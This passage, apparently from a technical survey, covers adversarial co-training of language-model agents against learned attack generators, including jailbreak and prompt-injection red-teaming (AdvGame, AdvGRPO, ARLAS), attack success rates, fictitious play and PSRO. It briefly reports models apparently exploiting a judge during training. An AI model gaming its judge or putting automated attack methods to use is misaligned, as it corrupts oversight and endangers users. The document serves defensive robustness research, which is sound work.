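Freezing one side makes the environment stationary for the other until the next swap. A generator that never learns would keep the policy's environment stationary throughout training, but the policy would be less robust. Paulus and colleagues tested this in AdvGame with a generator that learned only to format its output correctly. On WildJailbreak, attacks succeeded 16.6% of the time against the resulting policy, compared with 8.5% when the generator also learned to attack. On HarmBench the difference was small, 5.1% compared with 4.7%.

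Developers can also let the two sides learn at different speeds. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, the generator's learning rate is ten times the policy's, and the generator takes up to 128 optimization steps per round while the policy takes about 12. These settings favor the generator, which would otherwise fall behind, but the two learning rates aren't directly comparable because the generator uses GRPO and the policy uses DPO.

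Lowering the learning rate makes updates steadier. Tava measured the KL divergence between the generator and its original version after each update. It usually stayed below 3, but at the normal learning rate it spiked to 979 in the co-trained run and 2,562 in the run with a frozen policy. At half the learning rate, it never exceeded 1.2 in the first 19 updates, though the generator also progressed more slowly. The largest spike occurred with the frozen policy, so a changing opponent can't be the only source of instability.

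All these runs used *ratio clipping*, a standard part of GRPO. For each token in an attack, it compares the token's probability under the new model with its probability at the start of the update. Once this ratio has moved 20% in the direction the reward favors, the reward stops pushing it further. The ratio can still move past 20%, because updates for other tokens change the same weights. This may be why clipping didn't prevent such large spikes.

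Combining several rewards causes another difficulty, because the reward that varies most can dominate. In AdvGRPO, Bullwinkel and colleagues score the generator on the harmfulness of the policy's answer, with a weight of 1, and on the quality of the generator's prompt, with a weight of 0.5. Suppose almost every attack fails, so the harm scores in a group have a standard deviation of only 0.05, while the quality scores have a standard deviation of 0.30. In a plain weighted sum, quality then has three times the influence of harm (0.15 against 0.05), and the generator mostly learns to write better prompts rather than more harmful ones. Like Yang and colleagues' method, AdvGRPO standardizes each score separately, which here gives harm twice the influence of quality. But when the real differences in harm are tiny, standardizing also magnifies the judge's errors.

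The harm score is graded instead of pass-or-fail, which helps preserve the signal. The judge rates how well the answer matches the request ($a$), how harmful it is ($c$) and how detailed it is ($d$), each from 0 to 10, and the score is $a(c+d)/200$. A partly useful answer earns more than a flat refusal, so a group can provide a signal even if no attack fully succeeds.

### An ablation with three seeds

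Bullwinkel and colleagues tested three parts of their method by removing them one at a time. The full method updates each side for ten steps before swapping, starts with a generator already trained to attack, and standardizes the scores separately. They trained each version for 300 steps with three different random seeds. The table gives the average attack success rate and the standard deviation across seeds.

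| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.9% ± 1.2 | 21.8% ± 5.4 | 22.9% ± 5.8 |
| Swapping sides every step | 6.0% ± 1.8 | 22.9% ± 6.6 | 28.2% ± 5.9 |
| Untrained generator at the start | 7.1% ± 1.5 | 32.1% ± 16.9 | 29.4% ± 6.0 |
| Plain weighted sum of scores | 5.9% ± 5.0 | 30.4% ± 14.9 | 27.3% ± 4.3 |

The full method has the lowest average in every column, but three seeds are too few to establish most of these differences. Swapping every step instead of every ten changed the WildJailbreak rate by 1.1 points, far less than the spread between seeds. Starting with an untrained generator raised that rate by 10.3 points, but the uncertainty in the difference is about as large. The evidence for the pretrained generator is stronger on HarmBench, where the untrained generator raised the rate by 2.2 points, about twice the standard error of that difference.

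Without a pretrained generator, the standard deviation on WildJailbreak rose from 5.4 to 16.9. This would make sense if some untrained generators happened to find a working attack early and others didn't. Unlike Dai and colleagues, Bullwinkel and colleagues did not give the untrained generator extra steps to make up for the missing pretraining, so part of the benefit of pretraining may come from more training in total.

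### Whether GRPO is stable in co-training

Paulus and colleagues viewed GRPO less favorably. In their experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, both sides' rewards fluctuated sharply under GRPO, and the policy's reward on validation prompts declined. HarmBench attacks succeeded 14.9% of the time against this policy, compared with 4.7% against one trained by preference optimization. On Llama 3.1 8B, the GRPO policy resisted 98.3% of HarmBench attacks but answered only 45.6% of WildJailbreak's harmless requests, down from 98.8% before training.

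Bullwinkel and colleagues trained the same Qwen model with GRPO and reported stable runs, including the run whose policy matched AdvGame's on HarmBench. Several differences between the two setups might explain the disagreement.

| | AdvGame's GRPO version | AdvGRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | Both sides at every step | Ten steps for each side in turn |
| Generator at the start | Not trained to attack | Trained to attack |
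| Scores | A single reward for each side | Separate scores, standardized one by one |
| Judge | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-4.1 |
| Harmless requests | The generator rewrites them to provoke refusals | Unchanged |

The AdvGRPO ablation covers the first three rows. Training remained stable in every version, so none of those three features is essential on its own. But the ablation never removed all three together, and even swapping at every step freezes one side during each update. It also did not test the judge or the harmless requests.

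The two groups also judge stability differently. Bullwinkel and colleagues judge it by the policy's helpfulness, which stayed high on harmless requests that no generator had rewritten. Paulus and colleagues judge it by swings in both sides' rewards. The rewards in an AdvGRPO run also fluctuated before settling after about 500 steps, so the two groups may disagree less about the dynamics than their conclusions suggest. Paulus and colleagues say that better tuning or reward design might improve GRPO.

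Preference optimization succeeds in AdvGame because of how responses are judged and training data is generated, as well as the loss function. A judge compares two responses side by side, which Paulus and colleagues consider more reliable than scoring each one separately. The training data comes from copies of the two models whose weights are running averages of the trained models' weights. Because of this averaging, each side faces an opponent that changes more gradually. The table shows attack success rates with and without these features.

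| Version of AdvGame | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference optimization, full version | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Preference optimization, responses scored separately | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| Preference optimization, no averaged copies | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |
| GRPO, no averaged copies | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% |
| GRPO with averaged copies | 33.6% | 55.6% | 63.7% |

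Without the averaged copies, preference optimization did worse than GRPO on two of the three tests. Adding the copies to GRPO roughly doubled its attack success rates, probably because GRPO works best on the current model's own responses, while DPO can also learn from another model's. The choice of stabilizer therefore depends on the algorithm. These figures have no error bars, and results varied between seeds in the AdvGRPO ablation, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

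Scoring responses separately produced higher validation rewards for both sides than comparing them did, but a less safe policy. A developer choosing between the two versions by their training curves would therefore have picked the less safe one. Paulus and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to exploit the judge.

### When alternating training diverges

In a simple enough game, theory can show exactly when alternating training fails. Zhang, Hu and Başar, in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2020), study the alternating scheme of Pinto and colleagues in *linear-quadratic* control, where the system responds linearly and costs are squares. In their example, a single number $x$ measures how far the system is from its target. The policy applies a correction $u = -Kx$ and the adversary a disturbance $w = -Lx$, and the next value of $x$ is

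$$x_{t+1} = (2.7 + 0.45K + 0.15L)\,x_t$$

The system is stable if the multiplier in parentheses lies between −1 and 1, because $x$ then shrinks toward zero. The policy tries to minimize the total of $x^2 + u^2 - 2.0736\,w^2$ over time, and the adversary tries to maximize it. The last term penalizes the adversary for its disturbances.

Training can fail because of a bad starting point. With $K = -4.6$ and no adversary, the multiplier is 0.63 and the system is stable. But the charge is too low to restrain an adversary that trains against this policy. The adversary keeps increasing $L$, and when $L$ reaches about 2.47, the multiplier reaches 1 and the total cost becomes infinite. The adversary has no best response because it can always gain by increasing $L$ further.

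A better starting point isn't enough if each side trains for too long. With $K = -6.6$, the adversary's best response is $L = -2.56$, and the system remains stable with a multiplier of −0.65. If the adversary is then frozen while the policy trains, the adversary incurs a penalty of about $13.6x^2$ at every step for its disturbance, which counts in the policy's favor. At $K = -3$, the policy's own penalties are only $10x^2$, so it gains by letting $x$ grow. Gradient descent exploits this particular adversary by moving $K$ toward about −2.92, where the system becomes unstable.

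Zhang, Hu and Başar prove that training can converge under a different schedule, in which the adversary trains to its best response against each policy before the policy takes one small step. If the first policy can withstand its worst-case adversary, every later policy can too, and training converges to the equilibrium. The starting point can matter more than the schedule. In one simulation, they first adjusted an unsuitable starting policy to meet that condition, and even simultaneous updates then converged.

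Rewards for language-model agents usually have fixed limits, so they can't become infinite in this way. The result still supports short policy phases against a well-trained generator, but its proof assumes exact gradients. In practice, with sampled pass-or-fail rewards, a generator trained to its best response might win nearly every attempt, leaving the policy almost no successes to learn from.

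## Fictitious play and training against past opponents

A developer can work against forgetting, cycles and a moving opponent at the same time by keeping the old opponents and training against all of them. The oldest method of this kind is *fictitious play*, which the mathematician George Brown proposed in 1949 and published in 1951 as a way to solve zero-sum games. In each round, each side picks its best response to the average of everything the other side has done so far. As before, $L(\theta, \phi)$ is the attack success rate of generator $\phi$ against policy $\theta$. After $t$ rounds, the next choices are

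$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{t}\sum_{s=1}^{t} L(\theta, \phi_s), \qquad \phi_{t+1} = \arg\max_\phi \frac{1}{t}\sum_{s=1}^{t} L(\theta_s, \phi)$$

The past opponents stay frozen while the learner trains a new response, so it doesn't face a moving target. Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024) make this point in *Policy Space Response Oracles*, a survey of methods that train against populations.

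### Eight rounds of the email and web game

Suppose the policy starts by guarding email and the generator starts by sending email attacks, as in the earlier cycle. Each side repeats its last choice if two options are tied.

| Round | Email share of earlier attacks | Policy | Generator | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None yet | Guard email | Email | 20% |
| 2 | 100% | Guard email | Web | 80% |
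| 3 | 50% | Guard both | Web | 30% |
| 4 | 33% | Guard both | Web | 30% |
| 5 | 25% | Guard both | Web | 30% |
| 6 | 20% | Guard both | Web | 30% |
| 7 | 17% | Guard both | Web | 30% |
| 8 | 14% | Guard web | Web | 20% |

The policy finds "guard both" in round 3, as soon as the history contains both attacks, because it is the best response to an even mixture of the two.

The lapse in round 8 comes from the generator's long run of web attacks. Both attacks work equally well against "guard both", so the generator keeps sending web attacks because of the two early rounds of "guard email". Once email makes up less than a sixth of the attack history, "guard web" has a lower average failure rate than "guard both". The attack success rate falls to 20% in round 8, but an email attack on the new policy would succeed 80% of the time.

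The lapse lasts until the policy has played "guard web" often enough for the generator to switch to email. The policy returns to "guard both" in round 12, then lapses again in rounds 56 to 59 and 296 to 299. Each lapse lasts four rounds, and the gap between lapses grows about fivefold.

The average policy therefore keeps improving. If a developer picked one of the first eight versions at random for each task, the better attack would succeed 41% of the time. This falls to 34% with the first 59 versions and 31% with the first 299, close to the game's value of 30%. The generator's average keeps swinging between mostly web and mostly email, which does no harm because the generator has many equilibrium strategies with different email shares.

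### What the theorems guarantee

Robinson (1951) proved in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game* that fictitious play solves every zero-sum game with finitely many options. The proof divides play into long blocks. If every option was a best response at some point in a block, the options' running totals must be close together at the end of the block, which limits how far the averages can be from equilibrium. If some option was never a best response, the block is also play in a smaller game without that option, and the theorem for smaller games limits how far the block can move the averages from equilibrium.

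In Brown's version the two sides update in turn, whereas in modern accounts they update at the same time, as Berger (2007) explains in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*. Robinson's proof covers both versions, and she noted that updating in turn seemed to converge faster in numerical examples.

Convergence can be extremely slow. Researchers measure it by the *duality gap*, which is the amount the policy could gain by best-responding to the generator's average play plus the amount the generator could gain by best-responding to the policy's average play. For a game with $m$ options on one side and $n$ on the other, Robinson's argument gives an upper bound on the gap of order $t^{-1/(m+n-2)}$ after $t$ rounds. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured a rate of $t^{-1/2}$ for every game, which is much faster when $m$ and $n$ are large.

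*A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (2014) disproved the conjecture for the case where an adversary breaks ties. That left open whether the conjecture holds under a fixed tie-breaking rule, and *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices* (2019) showed that it does for one simple class of games. Yuanhao Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, built a game with ten options per side where no ties occur after the first round and the gap still shrinks only as $t^{-1/3}$. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, extended this to $t^{-1/k}$ for every whole number $k \ge 2$, with a computer-checked proof. Their game for a given $k$ has $(k+1)^2 - 5$ options per side.

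| Case | Gap shrinks as | Extra play needed to halve the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Karlin's conjecture | $t^{-1/2}$ | 4 times as many rounds |
| Yuanhao Wang's game, 10 options | $t^{-1/3}$ | 8 times |
| Abernethy and colleagues' game, 76 options | $t^{-1/8}$ | 256 times |
| Robinson's bound, 10 options | $t^{-1/18}$ | 262,144 times |

Mathematicians designed these games to converge slowly, and the email and web game converges much faster. But each round of a language-model loop requires a lot of training, so even quadrupling the number of rounds may take too much compute. A theorem about the limit provides little information about a loop that stops after 15 rounds.

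The theorem also requires a zero-sum game. Shapley's *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* (1964) gives a non-zero-sum counterexample in which each side has three options and the averages circle the equilibrium forever. In rock-paper-scissors, which is zero-sum, the averages converge. Fictitious play chooses rock once, paper three times, scissors five times, rock seven times, and so on. Each run is two rounds longer than the last, so its share of the history shrinks toward zero. After 900 rounds the counts are 280, 300 and 320. In one version of Shapley's game, each run is about 1.47 times as long as the one before. The latest run therefore always makes up nearly a third of the history, so the average keeps moving.

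The theorem therefore doesn't cover most agent loops, which are only roughly zero-sum. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026) makes the game zero-sum by setting the generator's reward to the negative of the policy's average reward, which combines safety and usefulness. However, the generator writes the user's request, the tools and their outputs, so this reward also encourages it to make tasks impossible.

### From an average strategy to one network

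Robinson's theorem, like the one for regularized learners, applies only to the average policy. The latest network can be in a lapse, as in round 8. In rock-paper-scissors, the latest choice is always a single option, so an opponent can beat it every time, however long training has run.

A developer can train a single network to behave like the average of all past checkpoints, instead of storing them and drawing one at random for each task. Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, developed this approach for poker and called it *neural fictitious self-play*. Each player has two networks. The first learns a best response to the opponent by reinforcement learning. The second learns by supervised training to imitate everything the first has done since the start, and the second network's strategy is the one that approaches equilibrium.

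Imitating logs of complete games correctly weights each version's actions by how often that version reaches a given situation. Suppose an average policy uses version A for half its tasks and version B for the other half. A reaches a login form in 80% of its tasks and always types the password there. B reaches the form in 20% of its tasks and never types it. A therefore makes four fifths of the visits to the form, so the average policy types the password on 80% of visits rather than 50%. A network trained on the logs learns this 80% rate because four fifths of its examples at the form come from A.

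Learning depended on how the imitator stored past actions and how often each network played during training. The imitator's memory uses *reservoir sampling*, which gives every action ever recorded the same chance of still being stored. When Heinrich and Silver replaced this with a window of recent actions, learning diverged. If the imitator always played, there would be no new best-response behavior to record, so they let the best-response network play 10% of the time and the imitator the rest. Raising the best-response network's share to 50% made progress stall.

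In Leduc poker, a six-card game, the method reached an exploitability of 0.06, about the same as an exact version of fictitious play after 1,000 iterations. DQN, a standard reinforcement learning method, stayed highly exploitable. Training a network on DQN's average behavior didn't fix this, apparently because DQN's games covered too narrow a range of situations.

Heinrich and Silver tested a version of the imitator that always takes its most probable action in two-player limit Texas Hold'em, a full-sized game. It lost to the three best programs from a 2014 competition by 52, 17 and 14 thousandths of a big blind (the game's larger forced bet) per hand, while a player who always folds loses 750. This is a strong result for a program with no built-in poker knowledge, but the matches measure its strength against three opponents, not its exploitability.

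An average also includes the mistakes of early policies. In the email and web game, the average of the first eight policies fails 41% of the time against web attacks, while the single policy from round 3 never fails more than 30% of the time. If one good policy handles every attack, a developer is better off testing the checkpoints to find it. The average is most useful when the policy has to randomize, as poker players do.

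### How ARLAS uses old attackers

ARLAS, the web-agent system introduced at the beginning, applies the idea to prompt injection. Wang and colleagues cite fictitious self-play as a forerunner but take their method from Rosin and Belew's work on competitive co-evolution.

Training starts with imitation, because the base models rarely succeed as either attacker or agent. Larger models from the same families play both roles in 10,000 episodes. Wang and colleagues keep the episodes in which one side reached its goal, and train each smaller model to imitate the successes in its own role. Without an attacker, imitation raised Gemma 3 12B's task success from 38% to 50%, but it also raised the leak rate from 2% to 6%. Reinforcement learning later brought the leak rate back down to 3%.

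In each iteration of reinforcement learning, ARLAS then runs 16 episodes on each of 128 tasks. For every episode used to train the policy, it draws an attacker uniformly at random from all the checkpoints saved so far. Wang and colleagues train the attacker only against the latest policy so that it looks for new weaknesses in the strongest policy instead of repeating tricks that work only on old ones. Both models train through small add-on sets of weights, so storing many checkpoints takes little space.

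When all attackers in the pool are sampled with equal probability, the newest one supplies a smaller share of episodes at each iteration, falling to one in 15 by iteration 15. Over all 15 iterations, the first attacker supplies about 50 times as many episodes as the last, because it has been in the pool since the start.

The policy scores −1 whether it leaks information or merely fails the task, a weakness in the reward that the population can't fix. If none of the 16 attempts at a task succeeds, all their rewards match and ARLAS discards the group, so the policy learns nothing from leaks on tasks it never finishes. Wang and colleagues removed tasks on which a larger model succeeded no more than 20% of the time, which should make such groups less common. In the final Gemma pairing, about 30% of episodes ended with neither a leak nor a finished task.

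### How much the population helped

Wang and colleagues compared several ways of training Gemma 3 12B. "Latest against latest" is ARLAS without the population. "Evolved attacks" trains the policy on injections that a frozen model writes and revises. They also adapted SPAG, a method from text-based games, to web tasks. The first two columns of figures show leaks on unseen web tasks, and the last two show results on AgentDojo, which none of the policies trained on.

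| Policy | Leaks, average over attackers | Leaks, strongest attacker | AgentDojo attack success | AgentDojo tasks finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 19% | 55% | 6.3% | 24.4% |
| SPAG | 16% | 45% | 5.4% | 26.2% |
| Latest against latest | 15% | 41% | 6.6% | 23.5% |
| Evolved attacks | 15% | 39% | 6.5% | 25.7% |
| ARLAS | 12% | 34% | 5.4% | 25.8% |

Co-training without the population did no better than training on evolved attacks from a frozen model. Adding the population reduced leaks under the strongest attacker from 41% to 34%. However, that attacker was ARLAS's own final generator, and only the ARLAS policy had trained against that generator's earlier versions. The measurement is also noisy, since Wang and colleagues got 34% and 37% in two tests of the final ARLAS pair.

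AgentDojo is a fairer test because none of the generators wrote its attacks. Training against the population lowered attack success there from 6.6% to 5.4%. This gain is small, but it is large compared with the standard error of 0.1 points across three seeds. Wang and colleagues conclude that training against a population is critical for robustness. SPAG's result weakens that conclusion, since SPAG also pairs the latest policy with the latest attacker and reached the same 5.4%.

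The Gemma results show no sign of a cycle. Leaks to each saved attacker fell as the policy's reinforcement learning continued, so old attacks did not start working again. Wang and colleagues don't report the same comparison for the version without a population, so it is unclear whether that version cycled or was simply weaker.

Qwen3 14B improved much less, and unevenly. Its leak rate against the final attacker was 12% at the start, 11% after imitation, 14% and 10% after 5 and 10 iterations of reinforcement learning, and 17% at the end. The checkpoint from iteration 10 therefore leaked less than the final one, and it finished about as many tasks (40% against 38%). On AgentDojo, attack success fell from 1.6% to 1.4%. One possible reason for the limited improvement is that the model leaked so rarely at first that leaks had little effect on its reward, and most of the training went into finishing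 tasks. Qwen was not trained without the population, so only the Gemma experiments measure what the population adds.

### Where ARLAS departs from fictitious play

The policy's training in ARLAS closely resembles fictitious play, except that the policy takes a small training step in each round instead of computing a full best response. The attacker's training differs from fictitious play because the attacker trains only against the latest policy.

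In the email and web game, this change shortens the policy's lapse into "guard web" from four rounds under fictitious play to one. When the policy lapses in round 8, a generator trained against it immediately switches to email. This raises email's share of the history to a quarter, and the policy returns to "guard both" in the next round.

The change is riskier if no single defense works. Without "guard both", the policy guards whichever channel has carried more attacks, and the generator attacks through the other one. Every attack after the first round then succeeds 80% of the time. The average policy splits its guard evenly and would limit any attack to a 50% success rate, but ARLAS returns the last policy.

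Robinson's theorem doesn't apply when one side ignores the history, but a different guarantee can take its place. Suppose the generator finds a best response to every policy, and the policy's average loss over $T$ rounds is at most $\varepsilon$ above that of the best fixed policy in hindsight. Write $\bar\theta$ for the average policy and $v$ for the value of the game. Then

$$\max_\phi L(\bar\theta, \phi) \;\le\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_t L(\theta_t, \phi_t) \;\le\; \min_\theta \frac{1}{T}\sum_t L(\theta, \phi_t) + \varepsilon \;\le\; v + \varepsilon$$

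The first step holds because a single attack can't do better against the average policy than separate best attacks do against each version. The second step is the assumption about hindsight. The third step holds because no mixture of attacks can push the best policy's failure rate above $v$. The average policy is therefore within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible.

A policy that plays exact best responses to the history doesn't satisfy the assumption. In the game without "guard both", it loses 80% of the time, while either fixed defense would have lost about 50%, so $\varepsilon$ stays near 0.3. The regularized learners that Mertikopoulos and colleagues studied satisfy the assumption because they shift probability between defenses gradually. Small training steps might have a similar effect in ARLAS, but nobody has shown this for a language model.

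### Which past opponents to sample

The simplest alternative to equal probabilities is to favor recent opponents. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, tested this on simulated robots that wrestle in a sumo ring. When robots trained only against the latest opponent, one side often became much stronger early and the other never recovered. Bansal and colleagues compared four rules for choosing opponents, each drawing evenly from a different stretch of the history. They trained one agent with each rule and played the four against one another. The table gives each agent's average win rate, and the matches it did not win include draws.

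| Opponents drawn from | Humanoid robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| The latest version only | 25% | 34% |
| The last 20% of training | 40% | 36% |
| The last half of training | 63% | 36% |
| All of training | 35% | 50% |

Training only against the latest version gave the lowest win rate for both the humanoid and the four-legged robot, but the best alternative differed between them. Bansal and colleagues suggest that an untrained humanoid falls over, so its opponent learns nothing, while an untrained four-legged robot is still an obstacle in a small ring. An early prompt injection generator may be more like the humanoid. If its attacks always fail, episodes against it add little to the policy's defenses, and sampling all past versions equally keeps using compute on them. The ranking of sampling rules comes from one trained agent per rule, so the exact order may not hold up.

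Favoring recent opponents can also hurt long-term performance. Heinrich and Silver ran an exact version of fictitious play that gives each new strategy a fixed weight in the average, so old strategies count for less over time. Play improved quickly at first and then leveled off, with worse final results for larger weights. They warn that a small pool that keeps replacing its past strategies could have the same problem.

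The opposite approach is to favor the opponents that currently beat the policy most often, as DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar did. In the invented cross-play matrix from the discussion of forgetting, the newest policy loses to its three stored generators 60%, 20% and 10% of the time. Sampling in proportion to these rates gives two thirds of the episodes to the first generator, whose attack the policy had forgotten how to resist. Equal sampling gives that generator one third, and sampling only the last two generators gives it none.

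This rule fails if a developer weights sampling too heavily toward the most successful attackers. Suppose the pool holds one email attacker and one web attacker, and the policy guards email. Their success rates are 20% and 80%, so proportional sampling produces 20% email attacks and 80% web attacks. The best response to that mixture is "guard both". Both attackers then succeed equally often, so the mixture becomes even and the policy keeps guarding both. But if the developer squares the success rates before sampling, email's share drops to 6% and the best response is "guard web". In the next round the shares reverse and the best response is "guard email", so the policy cycles even though the pool still contains both attackers.

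Hardest-first sampling also depends on good measurements. A generator that exploits a grading error, or sends an invoice request that no agent could judge correctly, stays at the top of the list and uses up training time without making the policy safer. Giving every stored generator a minimum share of training limits the damage and provides fresh results on attacks the policy seems to have solved.

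Sampling from a pool of past opponents cannot produce an attack that none of them uses, and checkpoints from one run tend to behave alike. Bansal and colleagues noticed that agents trained for a long time against opponents from one run did poorly against opponents from other runs. They trained three agents together from different random starting weights, with each facing current and past versions of all three. The best humanoid from this pool clearly beat the best of three humanoids trained separately. The pool made little difference for the four-legged robot, perhaps because separate runs had produced agents that fought in similar ways.

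## Policy-space response oracles

Fictitious play gives every past opponent the same weight, including early ones that rarely succeed. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) sets the weights from match results. The developer plays all the saved generators against all the saved policies, solves the resulting table as a small game, and trains a new generator and a new policy, each against the weighted mix of opponents in the solution. PSRO grew out of the double oracle algorithm, which is for games in which a computer can find exact best responses.

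### The double oracle algorithm

*Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) studies a robot that must cross a room while an opponent watches through hidden sensors. If the robot knew where the sensors were, a standard path planner would quickly find the best route. Because it doesn't, both sides do best by randomizing.

Writing out the whole game is impractical. With 100 possible locations and two sensors, the opponent has 4,950 placements, and the robot has a huge number of paths. But an equilibrium may need very few of these placements and paths, so an algorithm that finds the important ones can ignore the rest. On one map, the opponent could place a single sensor in 32 ways, and four of those had 99% of the equilibrium probability.

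An *oracle* here is any procedure that takes a mixture of opponents and returns a best response to it, as the path planner does for the robot. The double oracle algorithm uses one for each side:

1. Give each side one or more starting strategies.
2. Find an equilibrium of the *restricted game*, in which each side may use only the strategies in its population.
3. Ask each side's oracle for the best response to the other side's equilibrium mixture, searching the full game.
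4. If neither response improves on the equilibrium, stop. Otherwise add the responses to the populations and return to step 2.

When the algorithm stops, neither side can gain by switching to any strategy in the full game, so the restricted equilibrium is also an equilibrium of the full game.

The oracles also show how far the current solution is from the answer. Write $\sigma_\theta$ for the policy's mixture, $\sigma_\phi$ for the generator's mixture and $v$ for the value of the full game. Then

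$$\min_\theta L(\theta, \sigma_\phi) \;\le\; v \;\le\; \max_\phi L(\sigma_\theta, \phi)$$

The left side is the attack success rate when the best possible policy faces the current generators, and the right side is the rate when the best possible attack faces the current policies. A developer can stop once the two are close enough. On the robot problem, McMahan and colleagues found that their algorithms were at least ten times faster than solving the full game directly.

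### A run on the email and web game

Suppose the policy again starts with only "guard email" and the generator with only the email attack. The bounds are those in the formula above.

| Round | Policies | Attacks | Equilibrium of the restricted game | Bounds on the value | Policy's exploitability | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Guard email | Email | Guard email, email attack | 20% to 80% | 50 points | Web attack |
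| 2 | Guard email | Email, web | Guard email, web attack | 20% to 80% | 50 points | Guard web |
| 3 | Guard email, guard web | Email, web | Coin flip on both sides | 30% to 50% | 20 points | Guard both |
| 4 | All three | Email, web | Guard both, coin flip between attacks | 30% | 0 | Nothing |

The first two rounds add the same strategies that alternating best response would. In round 3, however, both attacks have equal weight, and the best response to that mixture is "guard both". Exploitability then reaches zero and the algorithm stops, whereas fictitious play keeps returning to "guard web".

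The run saves no work because the populations contain every strategy in the game by round 4. The method saves work only when the equilibrium depends on a small part of a large game.

### Replacing the oracle with reinforcement learning

No oracle can compute the best attack on a language-model agent. In 2017, Marc Lanctot and colleagues at DeepMind introduced PSRO in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, replacing the exact response with one trained by reinforcement learning. For a generator and a policy, a round works as follows:

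1. Run every saved generator against every saved policy and record the average results. This *payoff table* is a cross-play matrix.
2. Use the table to compute a *meta-strategy* for each side, which is a probability distribution over the members of its population.
3. Train a new policy against frozen generators drawn from the generators' meta-strategy, and a new generator against frozen policies drawn from the policies' meta-strategy.
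4. Add both to their populations and run the missing pairings.
5. Repeat until neither side's training finds a response that gains, or until the budget runs out.

Step 2 allows any rule for choosing the weights, and several older methods are special cases.

| Weights on the opponent's versions | Resulting method |
|---|---|
| All on the newest finished version | Alternating best response |
| Equal on every finished version | Fictitious play |
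| An equilibrium of the payoff table | Double oracle |
| All on the version still in training | Simultaneous training of both sides |

The invented cross-play matrix from the discussion of forgetting shows how equilibrium weights differ from weights based only on the newest policy. Policy 3, the newest, fails 60%, 20% and 10% of the time against generators 1, 2 and 3. The equilibrium weights for those generators are 55%, 0% and 45%. Sampling in proportion to success against policy 3 would give generator 3 only 11%, since policy 3 already resists it. Its equilibrium weight is higher because both of the policies that resist generator 1 are weak against generator 3, so a new policy has to handle both generators at once.

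In that equilibrium, policies 2 and 3 are each used half the time. One saved generator wins 65% of the time against policy 2, and another wins 60% of the time against policy 3, but none wins more than 37.5% of the time against the mixture. A developer who needed to release something immediately could therefore release both policies and pick one at random for each task.

The zero weight on generator 2 is risky because the next policy would never train against it and might lose its defense. Lanctot and colleagues warn that responses to an equilibrium may generalize poorly to situations that no equilibrium strategy produces. They therefore guarantee every population member a minimum weight. One of their rules, *projected replicator dynamics*, gradually raises the weight of members that do better than the current mixture and lowers the weight of the others, but never below that minimum.

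### Agents that fit only their own partners

Lanctot and colleagues wanted to know how badly agents overfit when they simply learn side by side, each treating the other as part of its environment. They trained the same pair of agents several times, changing only the random seed. Then they paired the first agent from each run with the second agent from every run and recorded the average combined score over 100 episodes. If $\bar D$ is the average for agents that trained together and $\bar O$ the average for agents from different runs, the proportional loss is

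$$R_- = \frac{\bar D - \bar O}{\bar D}$$

"A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning" introduced the term *joint policy correlation* for the way agents trained together do worse when paired with agents from other training runs. Its main test was laser tag, where two agents with a limited view move around a map and each scores a point for hitting the other twice with a beam. On the smallest map, pairs that had trained together scored 30.44 and pairs from separate runs scored 20.03, a loss of 34.2%.

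The researchers compared these agents with agents trained by *deep cognitive hierarchies*, an approximation of PSRO that trains a fixed number of levels in parallel. Each level learns to respond to a mixture of slightly outdated copies of the levels below it, and estimates the mixture weights during training instead of storing a payoff table.

| Laser tag map | Loss with side-by-side training | Loss with ten parallel levels |
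|---|---|---|
| Small | 34.2% | 5.5% |
| Medium | 62.5% | 8.2% |
| Large | 71.7% | 15.0% |

Most of the benefit on the large map came from the first few levels. The loss was 24.6% with three levels and 15.6% with five. These figures are for agents that play the whole mixture. Using only the top-level agent raised the loss to 14.7% on the small map and 27% on the medium one, but lowered it slightly to 11.8% on the large one.

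The size of the problem depends heavily on the game. Side-by-side training caused almost no loss in two other games, where agents collected apples or tried to reach a destination, presumably because they had little need to coordinate. Laser tag is also not zero-sum, since the tagged agent loses no points, and the experiment measured lost score rather than vulnerability to an attacker.

A developer can adapt the test to prompt injection by training the whole loop from several seeds and attacking each policy with the generators from the other runs. The developer can measure the attack success rate instead of the combined score, which is always zero in a zero-sum game. If the other runs' generators succeed much more often than the policy's own generator, the policy has overfit to that generator.

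Lanctot and colleagues also compared their methods with neural fictitious self-play on Leduc poker. PSRO and its parallel version reduced exploitability faster at first, but fictitious self-play eventually reached a lower level. Fictitious self-play averages behavior separately at each decision, while PSRO picks one complete policy at the start of a game. The researchers think this made PSRO's average strategy less accurate late in a hand. PSRO won more chips from weak fixed opponents.

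### How many rounds it can take

PSRO reaches an equilibrium of any finite zero-sum game in a finite number of rounds if the responses and equilibrium weights are exact. Bighashdel and colleagues explain that PSRO with trained responses still converges eventually if training always has some chance of finding an improvement when one exists. However, there is no limit on how many rounds this could take, and a developer can't check the condition for a language model.

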